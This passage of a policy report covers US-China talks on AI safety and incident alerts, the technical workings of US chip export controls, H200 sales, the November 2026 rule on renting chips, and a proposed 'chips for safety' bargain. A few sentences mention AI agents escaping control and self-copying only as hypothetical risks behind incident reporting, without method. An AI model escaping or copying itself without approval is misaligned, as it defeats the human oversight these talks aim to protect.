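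Chan would start even smaller, with what he calls "selective sharing". The two sides would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good first case, because both governments could compare how they would have handled it without revealing secrets.

McGuire and Triolo have argued for going beyond technical exchange to constraints on AI development and agreed red lines. But McGuire said in a panel discussion that September's modest results might be close to the most the present relationship could produce. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so a limit that locked in the American lead would have little appeal in Beijing.

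James Andrew Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, rejected arms control as a model for now. He told the Brookings event that the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data such negotiations need. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. Abiri suggests that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The two countries would then move from comparing tests to deciding which ones to require.

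Some observers doubt that even the modest version will work. Analysts told The Straits Times that mistrust, competition and the absence of private companies could weaken the alert system. The companies' absence matters because their engineers will usually be the first to know that an agent has escaped. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that formal talks with China on AI governance had almost no support among American policymakers.

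Each side also suspects the other's motives. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race. A technical exchange could feed these suspicions. Explaining how engineers stopped an agent from escaping would also reveal something about what the agent can do, so either side could use the meetings to gather intelligence. Governments could also cite the talks as a reason to delay rules at home.

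### The experts who met first

Private experts had discussed many of these problems before the governments did. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University began in 2019. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired Marine general who then ran Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In 2024 the participants published a shared glossary of AI terms, but the two governments have not yet published a definition of "incident".

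Computer scientists have met separately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Six months later, in Venice, they called on governments to set up national authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents, and then to have those authorities prepare a joint emergency plan. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Triolo now recommends much the same order, with countries setting up incident reporting at home before they arrange warnings abroad.

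Companies have taken part in unofficial talks too. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

Chinese experts disagree about the catastrophic risks of AI. According to Lucero, many specialists in China considered these risks remote, but Yao and other Chinese signatories publicly warned of them. Fu said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between the US and China were hindering work on AI's dangers.

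Unofficial experts can draft definitions and test ideas that diplomats would be embarrassed to raise, but they cannot order a ministry to respond. Chan told the Brookings event that this was why even a limited official dialogue mattered, and that it needed a "green light from the top" on the Chinese side.

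## How do US chip controls work, and what can China buy?

The American chip controls, unlike the AI dialogue, are law, and companies that break them can face large penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The equipment was worth $126 million, and the law caps the penalty at twice that value.

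The US has changed the controls repeatedly since 2022. A Chinese company can now apply for a chip that it could not get in 2023, but will find it harder to rent the same chip in Malaysia.

### The military purpose

The Biden administration issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced computers to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It lists other uses, including autonomous military systems, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The use of AI in military decisions, which Bessent says the presidents discussed in Shenzhen, was therefore one of the original reasons for the controls.

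BIS required a licence to send any advanced AI chip to any buyer in China, military or civilian, and it normally refused one under a policy called "presumption of denial". A company that wanted chips to recommend videos had little more chance of getting them than a weapons laboratory did. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between private companies and the defence industry, makes it hard for an exporter to know where a chip will end up.

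The drawback of such a broad rule is that armies can do a lot with few chips. A program that recognises missile launchers can run on a small processor inside a drone. Buyers who want a hundred thousand advanced chips are mostly companies that train large general models and serve them to the public. The controls probably affect China's commercial AI industry first, and its armed forces later and less directly, because the armed forces can't use models that the industry would otherwise have built.

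The 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking machines, because otherwise China could have made the chips it was no longer allowed to buy. These limits apply to factories that make advanced processors and memory. Americans also need a licence to help such a factory in China, even if they cannot tell what its chips will be used for.

The Dutch company ASML has never shipped its most advanced chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. Chinese factories use older machines, whose light has a longer wavelength, and print the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the one before, so the factories make fewer chips and throw more of them away.

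BIS tightened these limits in August 2025 by ending an exemption that had let a few foreign companies with factories in China import most American equipment without individual licences. BIS said it would license what the companies needed to keep their existing factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS revised the chip controls in October 2023 and based them on total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in that month's rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*:

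TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate calculations per second) × (bit length)

In a multiply-accumulate calculation, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula begins with a 2. The bit length is the amount of memory each number takes up. Numbers with more bits are more precise, but a chip handles fewer of them per second.

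Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Since this figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, the chip is half as fast but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises twice this speed for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros, but BIS does not count the higher figure.

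A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. The H200 has more than three times that.

Buyers could get around a limit on single chips by linking many smaller ones, so BIS also looks at performance density, roughly the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is restricted if it is small enough. There are two tiers of restriction. The lower one starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

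Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. Its main chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, just below 3.2.

The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP, which measures only how fast a chip calculates. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's numbers from memory, and this often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100, which has almost seven times its TPP. Chinese companies were therefore buying a chip that was poor for training models but quite good for running them.

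### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

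By then Beijing had started to discourage buyers. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider control or disable a chip. State media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

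On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 has between six and seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January, set out the detailed terms. Exporters still need a licence for the H200, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 that can read less than 6.5 terabytes a second from memory. The memory limit addresses the weakness that the H20 had exposed. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit existing products, since the MI325X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, has a TPP of 20,919.

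An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that those customers need.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must check who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places.
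- An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, though it may test only a sample of the chips.
- The exporter must certify that the sale does not breach the separate bans on military users and uses.

The first two conditions protect American customers more than they restrict Chinese ones. The laboratory can confirm that the chip is the model named on the licence, but it cannot tell how the buyer will use it. BIS relies on promises from the exporter and the buyer about that use.

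The laboratory visit also lets Washington collect its money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which had cast doubt on the H20 deal. But Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the government can charge a 25% import tariff when they enter the United States for testing. The Chinese government reportedly worries that someone could tamper with the chips while they are in the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

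The January rule relaxed the policy only for chips going to China. If a Chinese company wanted the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still refuse a licence by default. In guidance on 31 May, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*).

### How many H200s arrived

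By May, the US government had cleared about ten companies to buy Nvidia chips, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Engadget, citing Reuters, reported that each could buy up to 75,000 chips, and later reports gave a limit as high as 100,000. Nvidia had not yet delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after receiving guidance from the Chinese government.

China also has its own licensing system. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, has to approve every purchase, and for months it allowed almost none. The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Those deliveries made up about 5% of the more than 400,000 chips that the two companies and Alibaba had permission to buy in January.

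Regulators told the companies to keep most of their remaining allowance in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity for it. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 125 megawatts. Hong Kong's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. A new cluster meant to relieve the shortage will not open until 2029.

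By mid-November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Running them would take about 750 megawatts, more than Hong Kong's data centres have now. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, which suggests that a few tens of thousands had reached the mainland.

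On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Nvidia had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price, so Nvidia had probably not counted most of them as sales. Kress did not say why shipments had stopped or whether they would resume.

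### What the November rule covers

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in another country, have someone smuggle them in, or design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) shows how the rule of 16 November addresses all three methods.

Under the new limit on renting, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese. The rule also covers Macau and more than twenty countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It applies too when a customer from an unrestricted country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according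 to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Dividing 12 million by the H200's TPP of 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre goes over the limit with its 758th chip. Some news reports rounded this to "about 750". Others, including VOA, gave about 330 because they were counting newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the same calculation gives 333.

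| Chip | TPP | Can a supplier sell it to China? | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | With a licence, considered case by case | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | With a licence, considered case by case | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | BIS presumes refusal | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | BIS presumes refusal | 223 |

This is a low limit. The servers needed to hold 758 H200s number only 95 and draw about one megawatt, while BIS had earlier asked exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. But 757 chips are still useful. Each H200 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so 757 of them running at full speed could train a model that needs 10^25 operations in about five months. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, training would take just over a year. A company could do that legally without a licence, but its model might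 be out of date by the time it was finished.

A Chinese company might also try to rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. BIS counts the chips together if the sites are linked, including by sharing work over a network, but it may not if the operators are unconnected. Renting from unconnected operators would help little with training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering users' questions, since different data centres can answer different people.

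### Checking the customer's customers

The rule depends on what a supplier knows, so BIS had to stop suppliers from choosing not to ask. Anyone who sells chips to a foreign data centre must find out how it checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Norway filled up with European customers and later signed a large contract with a Chinese company, it would need a licence for chips it already had. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

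To curb smuggling, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. It considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach forbidden users. The first four had become some of the world's largest importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that Washington may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

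A foreign factory that makes an advanced processor generally has to assume that the chip is restricted unless it can show otherwise. National Law Review (2026) reports that the rule also removes two ways of showing that a chip is unrestricted when its designer is from China or a number of other countries. These designers will now usually need approval from BIS.

### The exemptions

American companies are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries only if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on the shipments. The limit on renting applies to them too, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would need permission to offer ByteDance 5,000 chips.

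BIS also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees next. This matters a lot to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Systems that generate text or images do not qualify. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it gives data centres that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

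The largest gap is in the United States. Chips installed in Texas have never been exported, so the rule does not cover them, and a Chinese company could rent thousands of them. American authorities have far more power over a data centre in Texas than over one in Johor, which makes the gap more understandable, but it fits poorly with the aim of denying China the computing power.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

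The law behind the controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives BIS power over the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. When a company rents computing power, it sends in data and gets results back, while the chips stay where they are.

BIS used to accept this argument. Its earlier advice, quoted by WilmerHale, was that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the power to regulate that service. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. A company that challenged the rule in court could ask why BIS wanted Congress to grant a power it now says it already had.

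BIS argues that it is still regulating the chips. When a data centre changes from a permitted use to a forbidden one, BIS treats the change as a "transfer" of the chips within the foreign country. This stretches the word, because the chips stay in the same rack and keep the same owner. But American export controls have long depended on how a buyer will use an item as well as where it goes, so the argument is not absurd. It is stronger for new chips, which the supplier is exporting, than for chips that a foreign data centre bought years ago.

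Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips "for" a Chinese company anywhere in the world. BIS now says this rule has always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. Companies that relied on the earlier advice may have unknowingly broken the law for three years, and BIS is inviting them to report themselves.

Few companies are likely to test any of this in court soon, because a data centre that defied BIS could lose its supply of American chips long before a judge ruled.

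### Is China short of computing power?

In July 2026 someone leaked what appeared to be a transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. The transcript may not be genuine, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. According to Tom's Hardware, Liang said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but had been allotted 16,000, or 8%. He put Huawei's total capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, to be shared among all of China's AI companies, and expected the shortage to last about three years.

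Chinese companies increasingly run finished models on domestic chips, but they are still thought to train their best ones on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek, for example, repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received would make a serious training cluster, but American laboratories now use systems with more than 100,000 chips.

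Huawei rates its Ascend 910C at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of 12,800. If all 750,000 of the chips Liang mentioned were of this type, they would total about 9.6 billion TPP. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong total about 9.5 billion. By this rough measure, Beijing is holding back about as much computing power as Huawei can produce in a year, so Washington is not the only cause of the shortage.

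Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall, but nobody knows how much. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the central estimate is roughly right, smugglers brought more chips into China that year than the mainland is known to have received under H200 licences by November 2026. American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a network accused of trading in at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

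### How far Chinese chipmakers have come

Nvidia shipped the most AI chips in China in 2025, according to the market research company IDC. Chinese suppliers shipped about 41% of the total. Huawei accounted for about half of the Chinese suppliers' shipments, and Cambricon, a smaller designer in Beijing, for less than a tenth. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, told investors that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, but that figure applies to the months when Beijing was blocking almost every order.

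Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than forty times what it had been a year earlier, though it grew from a low base. The company does not own a factory, so it competes with Huawei and others for the limited number of advanced chips that Chinese factories can make.

China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate counts only released models, and both sides have released several strong ones since then. Chinese developers have kept fairly close partly by using their computing power efficiently and partly by renting and smuggling chips. American companies say some of them have also copied American models.

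### Have the controls slowed China or helped it become self-reliant?

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese developers want more chips than they can get, especially Nvidia's. Nobody knows how large the seven-month gap would have been without the controls, so it does not show that they have failed. With free access to chips, Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead. The limits on chipmaking machines also help to explain why Huawei cannot make more chips.

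Opponents argue that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on their own. Before 2022, a Chinese internet company had little reason to choose a slower Chinese chip with unfamiliar software. Once it had no choice, its engineers began to find and fix the chips' faults, and its purchases paid for the next design. Huang made this case for months while lobbying for H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, made a related argument in January, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

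The H200 has been a fair test of that argument, and so far the results have not supported it. Washington offered a far better chip than the H20, and Beijing let in only a small fraction of the orders. China also wanted to make its own chips before the controls began, and its government set up a national fund for the industry in 2014. Huang's side can reply that the offer came too late. By 2026 Washington had cut off one chip after another, and Beijing had good reason to think it would do so again.

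On present evidence, the controls have slowed China's AI companies and increased demand for Chinese chips. The slowdown is easier to see, because developers are already short of computing power, while a stronger Chinese chip industry is still mostly a forecast. How long the slowdown lasts depends more on China's access to chipmaking machines than on its access to foreign chips. If Chinese factories learn to make advanced processors in large numbers, Washington will lose most of its influence over China's chip supply, whatever it decides about H200 exports.

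## Why are chips tied to the talks, and has either side traded them for limits?

While Washington still has influence over China's chip supply, it could try to trade some of that influence for Chinese promises about AI. Neither government has announced such a trade. Washington has relaxed chip-related controls in earlier dealings with Beijing, but in return for minerals and money.

### Reward, substitute or grievance

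Washington could relax its export controls to allow sales of more or better chips if China accepted limits on AI or new safety duties, a bargain that analysts call "chips for safety". The controls could also substitute for an agreement, because Washington would not need Beijing to promise not to build a dangerous system if Chinese developers could not get enough computing power to build one. Or the controls may mainly be a grievance that makes Chinese officials less willing to discuss AI's risks.

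Since 2022, the United States has restricted chip sales to China and China has objected, but the record shows no easing of controls in return for limits on AI use. The clearest example of a restriction tied to AI use is the October 2022 rule, which BIS justified partly by China's use of advanced computers in military decisions. Restrictions suit Washington because it can impose them without China's agreement. But they do little about small drones, and they don't limit American forces, as China would surely want any agreement to do.

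### What China asked for under Biden

Xi regularly raised US chip controls in his talks with Biden, as Kyle Chan recalls in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*. Former Biden officials cited in the article say that Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 tied progress on AI safety to removing the controls.

This is the closest thing to a chips-for-safety offer in the record, but the evidence comes only from the American side. The Chinese account of Geneva includes a protest but no offer. The article doesn't specify what safety measures China would have taken, so the demand may have been more a reason for refusing to go further than an offer. Singer writes that the idea was rejected in 2024. Beijing did not always insist on the link, since it accepted the Lima sentence while the controls were still in place.

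### How minerals became part of the dispute

China's most effective response to American controls has been to restrict mineral exports, including rare earths. These are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors and guided missiles. Rare earths are not especially scarce, but separating them takes a long series of chemical steps. China does about 90% of that work, so a new mine in another country is of little use without a new refinery as well.

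China also produces about 80% of the world's natural graphite and 99% of its primary low-purity gallium, which manufacturers refine for use in radar and some chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites these US Geological Survey estimates for 2025.

Since late 2024 the two governments have repeatedly answered each other's controls.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
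|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens controls on chip technology and equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs sharply and blocks sales of the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| May to July 2025 | Restricts chip design software, then lifts the restriction and allows the H20 again | Lets more rare earths through |
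| September and October 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own by half or more | Announces much wider rare-earth controls |
| Busan truce, October 2025 | Suspends the blacklist extension and lowers tariffs | Suspends the wider controls and the December 2024 ban |
| November 2026 | Limits the renting of chips in other countries | Extends its suspensions into January 2027 |

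The Chinese controls of October 2025 resembled the American chip rules. They would have required a Chinese licence even for some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. They also set case-by-case review for rare earths meant for making advanced chips or developing AI with possible military uses.

At Busan that month, Trump and Xi each agreed to suspend their newest controls for a year. The American blacklist rule mattered to the chip industry because many Chinese chipmakers on the list have subsidiaries that were not on it. The main limits on AI chips stayed in force, but the truce tied a chip-related control to the supply of minerals, so if either side restores its suspended controls, the other can respond by restoring its own.

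The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but Bessent announced in September that it would run until 10 January 2027 (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). On 9 November, China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). Its pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports now runs until 27 January. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China still requires ordinary export licences and bans exports to American military users (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

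American officials have openly described chips as part of this trade. When Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the US had included them in its deal with China over magnets. That December, the US went further by relaxing its rules on the H200, and asked for 25% of the proceeds. Neither government reported any Chinese promise on AI in return for either chip.

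### Were chips on the table in 2026?

After the Beijing summit in May, two American accounts seemed to conflict about whether chips were discussed. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Trump told reporters the same day that the H200 "did come up" and that "something could happen on that", The Star reported.

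Both may be right. Washington had already cleared some H200 sales, but Beijing would not let Chinese companies buy the chips, so the two sides could discuss the sales without discussing American controls. Greer called the purchases a "sovereign decision" for China. He also said that 15 to 17 American chief executives at the meeting had spoken about their own companies' issues. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was travelling with Trump, so he may have raised the subject.

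Greer called the controls "fluid" and said they depended on the threats, on what was commercially available and on what China could already do. He did not mention Chinese promises about AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* called the near-silence on chips surprising, given Huang's presence and the impasse over the H200.

In September Greer told CNBC that the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues". According to The Korea Times, he also said that nobody had raised the controls in the New York AI talks between Bessent and He, which Greer attended. China also left the controls out of its list of eight summit results, which supports Greer's account because Beijing had often used such texts to complain about American technology restrictions.

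Triolo thinks neither government would admit to progress on export controls, because any concession would look weak at home, so this silence may not mean there was none. He also thinks Beijing probably sought assurances in September that Washington would add no new controls. Washington added some within two months, so if Beijing did seek those assurances, Washington either refused to give them or broke them.

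### The rule issued three days before Shenzhen

In the week before the November rule, Chinese officials warned Washington against further limits on chip exports, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

The day after BIS issued the rule, China's commerce ministry said the American measures departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

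Neither ministry said which understanding it meant. The Straits Times read the phrase as a veiled reference to the trade truce, and Triolo had said in September that Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the Busan truce. But the terms the White House published in 2025 suspended the blacklist extension without promising that Washington would issue no other controls. Trump may have promised Xi more in private, but Beijing has not quoted any such promise.

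The rule did not spoil the summit. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and that Trump sat at the talks between Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the rule. It also reports that the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, and that Trump appeared to treat limits on the best chips as separate from continued sales of weaker ones. Two years earlier in Geneva, anger over the controls had dominated a meeting about AI. If the two governments held no AI session in late November, the rule may be why, but neither has said so.

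By early December China had announced no countermeasure that it linked to the rule. Its pause on the gallium ban was due to lapse after 27 November, and the commerce ministry extended it three days early, although letting it lapse would have been the easiest countermeasure. Shortly afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit.

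The ministry did announce new export controls on certain robots on 30 November. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* describes them as retaliation for American restrictions on foreign robots in July. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the ministry justified the controls by citing the robots' military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and did not mention chips.

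Beijing has good reasons to wait. Foreign data centres have until February to obtain licences, so nobody yet knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that China had "some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted. Xi also faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and would probably prefer a year without disputes with Washington.

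Beijing could retaliate in January simply by letting its pauses expire. The truce could also fail over issues that have little to do with AI. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and it complains that China has not eased rare-earth supplies to American companies as promised, according to Sky News Arabia. If the truce fails, both the chip-related and the mineral controls suspended at Busan could return.

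### The case for chips for safety

The best argument for trading chips for safety limits is that the two governments have agreed on so little without such a trade. The limit they accepted in Lima required neither to give anything up. A developer that has to hold back a profitable model until it passes a safety test loses revenue, and its government may want compensation. For China, that could be chips, which are what its developers are shortest of.

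The United States would also gain if Chinese developers tested their models for hacking ability before release, because criminals could use a published model to attack American hospitals. Washington might therefore license, for example, 100,000 H200s a year to Chinese developers that do this testing. It could also argue that its influence over chips will shrink as Chinese factories improve, so it should trade some of that influence while Beijing will still give something for it. Chinese companies that relied on American chips and software would have a reason to stay on good terms with the United States.

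In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, which takes no position of its own, Singer says that Washington should reject any such deal and that a grand bargain to relax the whole AI competition is "neither realistic nor desirable". He doesn't argue this in detail, but the rest of his article suggests a reason. He thinks China has begun to take extreme risks seriously for its own reasons. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. If China will do this work anyway, the United States would gain nothing by making concessions to secure it.

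Trading chips for safety measures could even make matters worse. Beijing would have a reason to delay the measures until it was offered chips, and the chips would speed up the AI development that the measures were meant to make safer. American opponents of chip sales, including some members of Congress and former Biden officials, argue that advanced chips would help China catch up and further its military ambitions.

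Some Chinese experts also prefer to keep chip exports out of the AI talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that discussing them in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the talks, according to TAG24.

Singer's view is persuasive for measures that each country would want even if the other did nothing. For example, no Chinese company gains by helping a terrorist make a pathogen. His view is weaker for measures that put a company at a disadvantage, such as a six-month delay while an American rival releases its model. Shared interest may not be enough to secure agreement on those measures, but offering something in return might be.

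### Delivered chips cannot be recalled

Any bargain would also have to settle which side acts first. Suppose Washington delivers 100,000 H200s, and Beijing promises that no Chinese laboratory will train a very large model without a safety review. Running at 40% of full speed, the chips could perform 10^25 operations, enough to train a large model, in about three days, and could repeat this more than a hundred times in a year.

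If a Chinese laboratory secretly skipped the review in the sixth month, Washington might never find out. If Washington did find out, it could stop further sales, but China would still have the 100,000 chips it received in exchange for its promise, and they would keep working for years.

China could instead go first by writing the safety review into law before any chips arrived. It would then bear the risk that Washington reversed its policy, as it did on the H20 in April 2025 and again three months later. But China could repeal its law if the chips never came, so it would lose less by going first than the United States would.

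The two governments have traded chips for minerals but never for limits on AI. This may be because both sides can easily check whether goods have arrived. An American carmaker knows within weeks if its magnets have stopped coming, and Washington can then stop chip shipments to China.

Selling chips in stages would reduce the risk to the United States. Instead of sending 400,000 chips at once, Washington could send 20,000 every three months for five years. If China broke its promise after the first delivery and Washington took a year to discover it, China would receive four more batches, or 80,000 chips. If Washington took only three months, China would receive 20,000 more. But if Washington never found out, China would receive all 400,000, just as in a single sale.

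Beijing's incentive to comply would also shrink with each delivery. It would have 380,000 chips left to lose after the first delivery, but only 20,000 before the last. To maintain that incentive, Washington would need to keep adding newer chips to the schedule. Beijing would also have to accept that an American official could decide every three months to halt its supply.

Rented access is easier to reverse because the chips could stay in Malaysia and the data centre could close a Chinese customer's account within minutes. If the customer was using the chips to answer its users' questions, its service would slow down or stop. But a customer that had used them to train a model could already have copied the finished model to China, where the cut-off would not affect it. A deal on rented access might therefore allow a lot of computing power for running models and much less for training them.

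The November rule restricts this kind of access. In principle, Washington could offer licences to data centres whose Chinese customers met agreed safety conditions. It has announced no such plan, and Beijing would have little reason to build its AI industry on computers that Washington could cut off access to.

The problem would be smaller if Washington asked for commitments it could verify. American experts can download a model that a Chinese developer has published and test whether it helps with hacking, but they cannot observe a Chinese general approving a list of targets. Trading chips for safety commitments would therefore suit rules for published models better than the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described.

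### Does Beijing still want this bargain?

Beijing seems to want its own chips more than relief from American controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to China seeing them as less urgent. Chan thinks the biggest change since 2022 is China's growing confidence that it can supply itself. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, and foreign suppliers' share to fall from 34% to 21%.

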